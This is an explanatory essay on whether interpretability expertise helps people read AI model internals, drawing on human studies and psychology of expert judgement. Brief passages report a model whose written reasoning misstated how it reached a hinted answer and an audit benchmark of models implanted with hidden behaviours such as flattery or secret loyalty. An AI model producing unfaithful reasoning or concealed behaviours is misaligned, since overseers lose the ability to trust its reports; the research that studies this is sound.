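# Does expertise help people evaluate the internals of AI models?

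## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Most of its methods end with a person looking at a set of images, a coloured map or a passage of text and drawing a conclusion about the model. Few researchers have tested whether specialists draw better conclusions than other people, and the answer depends a good deal on which specialists and which task.

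Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran one of the few direct checks, using a network that recognizes objects in pictures. In the fullest version of their task, a screen shows the nine images that excite one unit of the network most and the nine that excite it least, with two new photographs between them. The participant clicks on the photograph that should also excite the unit strongly, using one of three buttons to rate their confidence, and then sees the correct answer. Nobody tells the participant what the unit is for, and a person who guesses gets about half the trials right. One of the two experiments, with 23 participants, compared people who knew such networks with people who did not. A later section gives the results.

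### What there is to look at

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce, and they change with every input to the network. A unit is one place in the network where activations appear. It can be a single neuron or, in the experiment above, a feature map, which is one pattern detector that the network applies across the whole picture. The model internals are the weights, the activations and whatever researchers extract from them, as opposed to the inputs and outputs that any user can see.

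Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have no evident connection. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason researchers moved from neurons to features. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons that rises together when some concept is present. The survey's definition also requires a feature to have a causal role, so that turning it up or down changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept would suggest.

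The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few ingredients from a very long list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the sum like this:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation, each v is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the present input (zero for most of them), b is a constant and ε is whatever the features don't capture. Their list of features was 64 times as long as the activation, and ε accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. The procedure doesn't name the directions it finds, so somebody still has to look at when a feature is active and decide what it means. They can correctly describe when it is active and still be wrong about its role. Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that many extracted features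 may be non-causal or illusory. Some may also match concepts that people have no word for.

Here, an explanation is anything researchers show a person to convey why a model does what it does. The simplest kind is an example input. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists features in a table, and each row gives the text that activates the feature most strongly, a histogram of its activations, how often it is active and an error rate. A feature visualization is an artificial image that a program adjusts step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. A heat map colours the parts of an input according to their influence on the output. It shows which pixels or words mattered, but not what the model did with them.

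A feature description is a phrase that states what a feature means, and a language model often writes it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the procedure at the AI company Anthropic. A language model reads passages on which the feature is active and drafts a description, then uses that description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. No human reader takes part, so a high score is no evidence that a person could make the same predictions from the description.

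Many models write out step-by-step reasoning before an answer. This reasoning text is output, so it needs separate treatment from the internals, although people often read it as if it showed them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers about reasoning text. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers have central claims that depend on the text being a true account of the model's computation. They also describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but a trace of its internals showed that it had started from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer.

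Defenders of reasoning text reply that an account can leave things out without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that nobody should expect a compressed summary to list every influence on an answer. This is a fair point, and the sceptics partly concede it by classing some of their own examples as omissions. But it does not apply to the trigonometry derivation, which presents a method the model did not use.

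Newer tools make the distinction even less clear. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into prose, and its training rewards prose from which the activation can be reconstructed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this objective doesn't require the prose to describe the activation accurately, and that readers assume the prose is accurate because it is fluent.

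### Who counts as an expert

Expertise can mean three things here. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the model works on, such as a radiologist has for a model that reads chest scans. Interpretability expertise is knowledge of how networks work and practice with the tools for inspecting them. Practice on the specific task is narrower than either, and a student can get it in an afternoon by doing two hundred trials with the answers shown. A lay reader has neither domain nor interpretability expertise for the task at hand, so the same radiologist is a lay reader when the model plays chess.

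Studies don't always distinguish between these. Borowski and colleagues counted people as experts if they were familiar with, or had practical experience of, feature visualization "or at least CNNs", the type of image network in question. Someone who had trained such networks for years without ever inspecting a unit would qualify. Everyone also saw the right answer after every trial, so lay participants gained practice during the task. Comparing the two groups therefore tests what background adds when everyone gets the same practice.

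Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. They divide knowledge into formal (theory from books), instrumental (the use of tools) and personal (experience that is hard to write down), and ask whether each kind concerns machine learning, the data domain or the wider social and physical setting. A machine-learning engineer may have any mix of knowledge about the mathematics of a network, the software for building one and the tricks for making training work. Knowledge from one field can also help in another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews with medical practitioners who asked for a primer on AI but already understood, from other clinical technologies, that a model's output would not be perfect, and could propose cases on which to test it. The existing experiments are too small to separate all nine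 combinations, but the objection is a good reason to ask exactly what the members of each "expert" group knew.

A skilled reader of internals answers checkable questions correctly more often than other people do. Credentials, confidence and agreement with colleagues are easier to observe, and people use them as stand-ins for skill. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured all of these on one task, with 80 people who held at least a bachelor's degree. Each question showed a model's reasoning text on a school arithmetic problem, up to a certain sentence, and marked four earlier sentences. Only one of the four, if deleted, would have changed what the model wrote at that point. The researchers knew which one because they had tried each deletion and let the model continue writing.

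Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A background in science or engineering made no difference, nor did a master's degree or familiarity with reasoning text. Participants' expected scores had no detectable relation to their actual scores. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, which is far more agreement than chance would produce. The popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

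So people can have credentials, feel confident or agree with one another without being skilled. The study is weaker evidence about specialists, because it did not recruit interpretability researchers as a group and because a test can't easily show that one group is better than another when nearly everyone scores close to chance.

### Tasks with a right answer

To measure skill, a researcher needs ground truth, which is a correct answer known independently of the person judging, and a chance level, which is the score expected from blind guessing. Four kinds of task provide ground truth, but not all provide a clear chance level.

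In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and predicts what the model will do on an input. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed it as a human test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), and stressed that the person should predict the model's output whether or not it is correct. The two-photograph task is forward simulation with a unit's activation as the target. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a more open version, in which participants looked at the five images that most strongly activated a sparse autoencoder feature, named the concept, and then predicted whether the feature's response to parts of other images would be low, medium or high. The study began with 21 people and covered only two features, tree branches and bodies of water, because even these took 25 minutes on average. The time required partly explains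 why human studies in this area are so small.

Scoring above chance at predicting a model's final answer doesn't show that an explanation helped. Most models are right most of the time, so a reader can ignore the explanation, solve the problem and predict the model rather well. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by choosing test items so that the model was wrong on half of them. Giving the true answer every time then scores 50%, the same as random guessing on a two-way question. They also tested each of their 32 undergraduates on the same items before and after the explanations, so that any gain had to come from the explanations.

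The before-and-after comparison matters as much as the balancing. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers and gave them a balanced test with no explanations or examples of the target model's predictions. On several datasets the language models still scored above 0.7, when always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5. Reaching 0.7 requires matching at least 40% of the target model's mistakes, which they did apparently because the same items were hard for them, and the same might happen with people. Showing that an explanation helped therefore requires a comparison with unaided readers, who may already predict the model well above chance.

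Predicting the effect of a change is a closer test of causal understanding. In Hase and Bansal's version, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an edited input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps a passage fixed and changes the question about it, collecting one prediction without the explanation and another with it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) applied the idea to a network's internals by asking which of two square patches, laid over a picture, changes a unit's activation more. Both crowdworkers and experts took that test, on which guessing would score 50% on average. Levy and colleagues' deleted-sentence task is the same kind of test, with four options.

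Spotting a wrong model is closer to what people want from explanations in practice. Some studies ask about a single answer. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people predicted whether a model would correctly answer a question about a picture. They were right 57.18% of the time without heat maps and 56.87% with them, against a chance level of 50%. The unaided group matters because the second figure could look like a modest success when compared only with chance. Other studies ask about the whole model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants saw heat maps from several image classifiers, one of which relied on the background of the picture, and rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend each model. They did not convincingly reject the one that used the background. The researchers had built in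 that fault, so they knew which model was wrong, but a recommendation on a scale has no chance level. The sensible comparison is with how the same people rate a sound model.

Finding a hidden behaviour is the hardest of the four, since nobody tells the investigator what kind of flaw to look for. In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for hidden behaviours that a model's developers did not intend. Nobody knows for certain which flaws a real model has, so researchers train one into a model on purpose, called an implanted behaviour, and test whether auditors find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The auditor, an AI agent, submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them correctly describes the behaviour. Chance performance can't be calculated for open-ended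 answers, so the baseline is an auditor that can only chat with the model, which succeeded in 35.5% of runs. These scores don't directly measure human skill, though people can take the same test.

Many studies instead ask people how clear an explanation seems. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no specialist knowledge looked at features and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable. Marks and colleagues had crowdworkers rate features and neurons, and the crowdworkers rated the features much higher. Such ratings can be useful to a designer, but they are not scores, because a participant who answers "Yes" every time has made no claim that could turn out wrong.

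Clear explanations may not help people make correct predictions. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and compared the ratings with whether their predictions were correct. On the text task, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. They caution that this does not prove there is no link.

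An opinion about what a feature means can be tested, however, if it implies a result that can be checked. Marks and colleagues had a classifier that was meant to distinguish professors from nurses but had learned to rely on gender. A person read through the features it used and flagged those unrelated to the job. Switching off the flagged features raised accuracy on a balanced set of people from 61.9% to 88.5%.

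There are three competing views of what expertise should contribute to tasks like these. The first is that reading model internals is a learnable skill, which will grow wherever readers have reliable cues and quick feedback, the conditions under which psychologists find that practice improves performance. The second is that people, including specialists, mistake a plausible story for the mechanism, so experience may make their stories more convincing without making them more accurate. The third is that the tool used to explain the model limits how well readers can do, and that a better explanation will help an average reader more than years of training will help someone with a poor one.

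## When practice produces real skill

Whether people could learn to read model internals depends on when experience improves judgement and when it only makes people more confident. Psychologists have studied this question for decades. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement failed, while Gary Klein mostly studied professionals whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they agreed most of the time, and they named two conditions that must hold before anyone's intuition deserves trust.

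### Two traditions and the conditions they agreed on

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, which mediocre players often didn't consider. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master recognizes 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. When Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews, they found that each commander usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders recognized what kind of fire it was, imagined how the obvious response would play out, and went ahead unless they saw a problem. If they saw one, they adjusted the plan, and looked for another only when they couldn't fix the first.

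Kahneman's research tradition, heuristics and biases, began with evidence of failures in expert judgment. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence. Simple statistical formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman read the book a year later, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could tell how that person would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling remained just as strong, and he named it the illusion of validity. His first study with Amos Tversky found that experienced statisticians, including two textbook authors, also made errors when they relied on intuition. They chose unsuitable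 sample sizes, although they knew the rules for calculating them.

The two traditions disagree partly because they judge professionals by different standards. Klein's side compares them with the best people in the same field, who are often identified by asking colleagues. Kahneman's side compares them with the best possible use of the available information, which is much harder to match. A clinician who is better than a novice can still be less accurate than a formula. Peer opinion can also be misleading. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that an astrologer can reason consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and still predict nothing. They count someone as an expert only if knowledge gained from experience or training lets that person perform better repeatedly.

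Simon's argument that intuition is simply recognition brought the two sides together. In his account, a cue in the situation brings up information from memory, and that information contains the answer. If he is right, a nurse who senses that a baby is dangerously ill is doing the same kind of thing as a small child who recognizes a dog. Kahneman and Klein derive both of their conditions from this account.

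The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs that are stably related to the thing being judged. There are very probably signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but there are probably no public signs of where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on them. The person doesn't have to know what the cue is, just as a child can tell dogs from cats without being able to say how they differ, but somebody must be able to specify it in principle. Valid cues don't have to make the outcome certain. Poker counts as a high-validity environment because good players can learn to spot favourable bets, even though they lose many of them. Kahneman and Klein don't consider long-term political forecasting a high-validity environment. Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts for some fifteen years and found that his highly educated experts did no better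 than untrained newspaper readers.

People must also have the chance to learn the cues through prolonged practice, with feedback on whether their judgements were right that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount of practice needed varies widely. A child needs few examples to tell dogs from cats, while chess masters are said to need 10,000 hours. Larrick and Feiler advise caution about that figure because researchers got it by counting the hours of people who had become experts, and people without much talent tend to give up early. Some chess players became grandmasters in 3,000 hours. Repetition can also stop helping. A tennis player who spends years beating beginners reaches a plateau, and further progress takes what the psychologist Anders Ericsson called deliberate practice, which means working on a specific, unfamiliar task that will matter later.

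### Confidence, and where a person's skill stops

Neither condition depends on how sure the person feels. People can't tell by feel whether an intuition comes from skill or from a mental shortcut, because in both cases a single answer comes to mind. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of the students at top American universities say that the ball costs 10 cents, though a few seconds of checking would show them that it costs 5.

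Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very sure. Larrick and Feiler roughly estimate that when people say they are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Luck makes overconfidence worse, because in a field with no valid cues, some people will have a run of successes by chance and find it hard to believe that they have no skill.

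Klein has a reservation, because the weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists he knows of typically refuse to give opinions outside their own field and know who would be better qualified. Kahneman and Klein connect this modesty with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Confidence may therefore be some evidence of skill in occupations that already meet the conditions for it. This is little help to an outsider, who would have to check those conditions first and could then use them to judge the expert directly.

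Professionals also tend to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors may be good with hard data, such as the money customers owe a firm, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

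In finance, a feasible task and a hopeless one can look very similar from outside. Larrick and Feiler point out that there are many cues to what a share is worth, and that analysts tend to agree on the value. Predicting a change in the price is harder because it requires a valid cue that the other analysts have missed. They find the same pattern in American football, where specialists can estimate the winning margin quite accurately but cannot tell which team will beat the estimate. An analyst's success at valuation is therefore no evidence of an ability to pick shares, though a client will probably take it as evidence, and the analyst may too.

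Kahneman and Klein had different examples of fractionation in mind. Klein was thinking of people who do one job and occasionally meet a case unlike any they have seen, such as a doctor whose patient has symptoms that fit no familiar disease. He regards noticing the misfit as part of expertise. Kahneman was thinking of people who apply knowledge that works for one purpose to another. An intelligence analyst who gets ample feedback on short-term judgements may go on to make long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. The analyst has no misfit to notice, because nothing about the long-term case looks odd.

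### Tasks that reward practice

Seventeen years before Kahneman and Klein's article, James Shanteau tried to explain in *Competence in Experts* (1992) why some researchers kept finding competent experts and others kept finding flawed ones. He argued that they had studied different kinds of work. Cognitive scientists had concentrated on subjects such as physics, where the material is stable, and decision researchers on subjects such as clinical psychology, which involve predicting behaviour. In his theory, competence depends on five things: knowledge of the subject, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies and a suitable task. He thought that researchers had neglected the task, and he listed the task features that go with good and poor performance.

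| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | the thing they judge keeps changing |
| they judge objects | they judge human behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about what they are looking at |
| the problems are fairly predictable | the problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
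| the task repeats | each case is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks into parts | the problem does not break into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Shanteau's review found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, which prompted Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise.

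The ten features in the table are not separate causes. Predictability, repetition and feedback are roughly Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Decision aids and objective analysis are partly things a profession develops once it understands its work, so they may be results of expertise as much as reasons for it. A profession can also succeed without every feature on the left. Weather forecasters, for example, are among the best-performing experts psychologists have studied, even though the weather changes all the time.

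A yes or no in a table isn't enough to describe feedback, because bad feedback can be worse than none. Robin Hogarth illustrated this with a story that the medical writer Lewis Thomas told about a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. One of its physicians was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He made his diagnoses by feeling each patient's tongue with his fingers, and he was always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease.

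In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate, plentiful and clearly linked to the judgement it bears on, while feedback in a wicked one is missing, poor or misleading. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more exact by separating the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they have learned. An environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only through random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

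Their running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants. If this year's applicants are like those of previous years, the manager's experience of the test is a sound guide, apart from some noise. But that experience can mislead for several reasons. If the company never hired people with low scores, the manager doesn't know how they would have done. The local university may have lowered its standards without the manager noticing, so that nobody who could get a top score applies any more. The people hired may have had excellent mentors, which would make their good work weaker evidence about the test than it seems. Or the manager may actually be judging applicants by their looks, which have nothing to do with the job.

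More experience reduces random error but may do nothing to correct a systematic mismatch. The personnel manager could hire a thousand more high scorers without learning anything about low scorers. Larrick and Feiler describe the same problem in retailing. A shop manager with unsold stock knows exactly how far the order exceeded demand, but one who sells out knows only that demand was higher than the order. People in this position come to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in supply chain principles and have money at stake.

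People may predict worse in a kind environment than in a mildly wicked one if the kind one has enough random noise. Hogarth and colleagues argue that mistakes made in a kind environment must come from the person, for instance from combining the information badly, whereas mistakes made in a wicked one may come from the task. They also note that researchers can build kind environments. Hogarth and Soyer took probability problems that people usually get wrong and let participants watch simulated outcomes one after another. The participants then gave quite accurate answers and were confident in them.

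### The lens model

Psychologists have a way of putting numbers on these ideas. Suppose a forecaster predicts the next day's temperature on each of a hundred days, using the current temperature, the air pressure and the wind. Egon Brunswik's lens model treats these cues as a lens through which the forecaster sees the thing to be predicted. A researcher fits two formulas to the same cues, each a weighted sum. One predicts the actual temperature, and its weights show how much each cue matters. The other predicts the forecaster's answer, and its weights show how much the forecaster relies on each cue. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, connects the two formulas with the forecaster's accuracy:

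r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

Each letter stands for a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation.

- r is the person's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and what really happened.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between what really happened and what the best weighted sum of the cues would have predicted.
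- Rₛ is the person's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the formula fitted to those judgements. It is low for someone who gives different answers to the same information on different days.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the person gives the cues roughly the relative weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above 0 when the person makes use of something real that the formulas leave out, such as a cue that the researcher didn't list or a pattern that no weighted sum can express.

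When C is 0, only the first part of the equation counts, so a person whose G, Rₑ and Rₛ are all 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the same person does a less predictable task, with an Rₑ of 0.3, accuracy falls to about 0.24, even though the person weighs the cues exactly as well as before. Training can't do much about this, because even someone who used the cues perfectly, with G and Rₛ both equal to 1, would have an accuracy of only 0.3.

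The ceiling applies only to these cues and this way of combining them. Suppose the person with a score of 0.24 also has a little private information, so that C is 0.2. The second part of the equation then adds 0.08 and brings accuracy to about 0.33, which is above the ceiling. In this model, an expert can therefore exceed the ceiling by noticing things that nobody has written down. The equation doesn't account for constant errors, because correlation ignores them. A forecaster who predicted five degrees too warm every day would get the same r as one who made the same forecasts without that error.

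Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in the working paper *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 task environments from 78 papers. Accuracy averaged 0.55, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80, and matching 0.81, with a median of 0.91 for matching. People were generally good at working out which cues mattered, though matching averaged only 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues, compared with 0.88 in simpler tasks. Matching and consistency were about as high in noisy environments as in predictable ones. Differences in accuracy between tasks were associated mostly with matching and consistency, and less with predictability. This is compatible with the worked example, because it suggests that few of the tasks were unpredictable enough for the ceiling set by predictability to be the main problem.

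People whom Karelaia and Hogarth classed as experts matched their environments less well than novices did (0.68, compared with 0.83). But the two groups had mostly faced different tasks. The experts' tasks were less predictable, and the experts had a much higher value of C (0.17, compared with 0.03), which suggests that they were using information outside the formulas. After adjusting for both differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that expertise had no detectable effect on accuracy or matching. The experts did apply their own rules more consistently.

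These results have limits. If experts have some knowledge that the formulas miss, adjusting for C removes part of the expertise in question. The numbers are also averages over groups, and few of the original studies gave results for individuals. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann later objected, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, that earlier reviews had not corrected for problems such as measurement error, which could distort estimates of how much studies really differ. The safest reading is that one can infer little about a person's accuracy from their being called an expert unless one also knows the task.

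### Weather forecasters, lie catchers and chick sexers

Weather forecasting comes close to the ideal. Forecasters have reliable cues in the air pressure, the wind and the weather elsewhere. They make a prediction every day and learn within 24 hours whether it rained, by a definition that stays the same for years. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study in which Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared American forecasters' probabilities with what happened. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained 90% of the time. That is nearly perfect calibration, a match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

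A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Weather forecasters, however, are also accurate. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that human forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and agreed closely with one another. The forecasters did better than an operational forecasting model and about as well as a regression formula. Differences between forecasters were small next to differences between tasks, and the predictability of a task was an excellent guide to how accurate the forecasters would be.

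Police officers and judges show some of the same outward signs of expertise in lie detection. They spend years at it, and many believe they are good at it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combines results from experiments on 24,483 people. In a typical experiment, participants watch or listen to strangers, some of whom are lying, and judge who is telling the truth without equipment or background information. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and professionals did no better than anyone else. Participants recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

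*Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006), by Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer, also found that professionals were about as accurate as other people at detecting lies. The 2,685 professionals, who included police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists, averaged 55.5% accuracy, while the 11,647 students and other citizens averaged 54.2%. Experience and education had no meaningful relation to accuracy, and confidence had almost none, with a correlation of 0.05.

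Defenders of the professionals reply that the experiments are unfair. Many use trivial lies told by students with nothing to lose, and a detective in a real case can ask questions and check the answers against evidence. Maureen O'Sullivan and colleagues argued in 2009 that police officers do clearly better when the liars have a lot at stake. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that police can't tell when suspects are lying, but it gives much less support to the idea that they can detect lies from a stranger's manner. Most of the experiments test that ability, and it is what many people mean by a talent for spotting liars.

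Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions look doubtful in lie detection. An officer who decides that a witness is honest often never learns whether that was correct, and the lies that do come to light are a biased sample of all lies. But the main problem seems to be that liars behave much like truth-tellers. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond applied the lens model in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) and found that people's judgements depend on much the same behaviour that distinguishes the two groups, but that the differences in behaviour are very small. In the terms of the equation, matching is high and predictability is low, so people already judge almost as accurately as the behaviour allows. Hartwig and Bond concluded that teaching people better cues would help less than finding ways to make liars behave less like truth-tellers, for instance by changing how an interviewer questions them.

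In chick sexing, by contrast, the cue is excellent but beginners can't see it. Hatcheries that supply egg producers want to separate males from females on the day they hatch, when the two look nearly identical. A professional squeezes open the chick's cloaca, glances at it for less than half a second, and sexes about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. People in the trade said this took years to learn, and philosophers and psychologists came to treat it as a standard example of knowledge that nobody can put into words.

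Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested that idea in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987). They interviewed and watched a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks, and worked out what he was looking at. Then they showed 18 photographs, including rare and difficult examples, to people with no experience, who got 60.5% right. The researchers gave these novices brief instructions explaining where to find one small structure and that it bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females. When the novices judged the photographs again, they got 84% right, about the same as a small group of professionals who judged the same pictures. The novices also began to have trouble with the same pictures as the professionals, with the correlation rising from 0.21 to 0.82. This is good evidence that they were now using the professionals' cue and hadn't just got better at guessing.

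A large part of what looked like years of wordless experience turned out to be knowing where to look. The experiment doesn't show that a leaflet can replace a professional, because the novices had still photographs and unlimited time, whereas a professional has a live bird and half a second. The novices' 84% accuracy would also be too low for a hatchery. Speed, handling and the rare awkward cases still seem to take practice. But expertise can consist of a cue that somebody could simply tell a beginner, so when experts outperform laypeople on a task, the laypeople wouldn't necessarily need years to catch up. To find out whether they would, a researcher would have to include a group of laypeople who had been told the cue.

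A second example comes from neonatal intensive care, where Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't say how they knew. The researchers took them through particular incidents in detail and recovered the cues they were using, some of which had not appeared in any nursing or medical publication. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general medical knowledge might have misled a newcomer. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers confirmed the cues with nurses from another hospital and turned them into a training programme, which spread widely through the profession.

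Laboratory studies also suggest that people learn more from being told about a task than from seeing their results. In the experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people practised for about 100 trials on average, and their accuracy rose by 0.18, a 44% increase. They improved more when they were given information about the task, such as how much each cue matters. There was no evidence that being told only the result of each trial helped. The published version of the review, *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 environments and also found that information about the task was the most effective form of feedback.

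This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on prompt and clear results. The most likely explanation is that 100 trials are too few. When several cues matter and chance plays a part, a single outcome is weak evidence of which cue to trust. Earlier experiments had found that outcomes help with simple two-cue tasks but not with complicated, uncertain ones. Weather forecasters see thousands of outcomes. They also start with a textbook, and Larrick and Feiler think that accounts of expertise give this too little weight. Medical students, for example, first learn what thousands of earlier studies found instead of rediscovering treatments through their own patients. They then practise applying that knowledge on the wards with an experienced doctor to correct them.

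Telling people the cues can make those who already know how to look less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors were more accurate when they read the list before looking, presumably because they noticed features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list than with the photograph alone. Every item on the list was true, but only some were relevant to the diagnosis, and the experienced doctors had already learned which ones to ignore.

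## The view that reading model internals can be learned

The case that reading model internals can be learned rests on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, valid cues and practice with feedback. Neural networks arguably meet these conditions better than most things professionals have to judge. The argument has four premises. Networks contain recurring regularities that a reader can learn. A reader can test a guess about a unit or feature within minutes by removing or amplifying that unit or feature and watching what the model does. Hundreds of such tests amount to practice with feedback. People who get such practice on material with valid cues usually improve.

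A trained network is convenient to study. It produces the same activations whenever it receives the same input, and a researcher can examine its parts one at a time. A researcher can also remove one of its features and rerun it as often as necessary, whereas a clinical psychologist can't rerun a patient's life with one event removed. These properties match four of the task characteristics that Shanteau associates with good expert performance: a stable object, a repeating task, available feedback and a problem that breaks into parts.

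### The natural-science approach

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) first stated this view, although it is about how to do research, not how to train readers. It compares interpretability to biology after the invention of the microscope. It suggests studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by examining single units and the connections between them and making claims that an experiment could refute. Other researchers wanted to evaluate the field's methods with benchmarks or user studies.

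"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that networks consist of features that people can understand. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, small parts of the network that carry out recognizable steps. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The third matters most for learning, because without it, experience with one network would be of little help in reading another.

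Olah and colleagues' most thorough example was the curve detectors, units in an image network called InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. They tested this description in seven ways. They synthesized images to excite the units and got curves. They looked at photographs that excited the units strongly and at others that excited them moderately, which contained less perfect curves. They tried artificial curves at many angles, and they rotated photographs until one unit stopped responding and the next one started. They read the weights leading into the units and found an arrangement that would detect curves. They checked that later units used the result to detect circles and other rounded shapes. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Any of these tests could have failed, so together they are much better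 evidence than striking pictures. Even so, Olah and colleagues couldn't rule out that the units also respond to something else that rarely appears.

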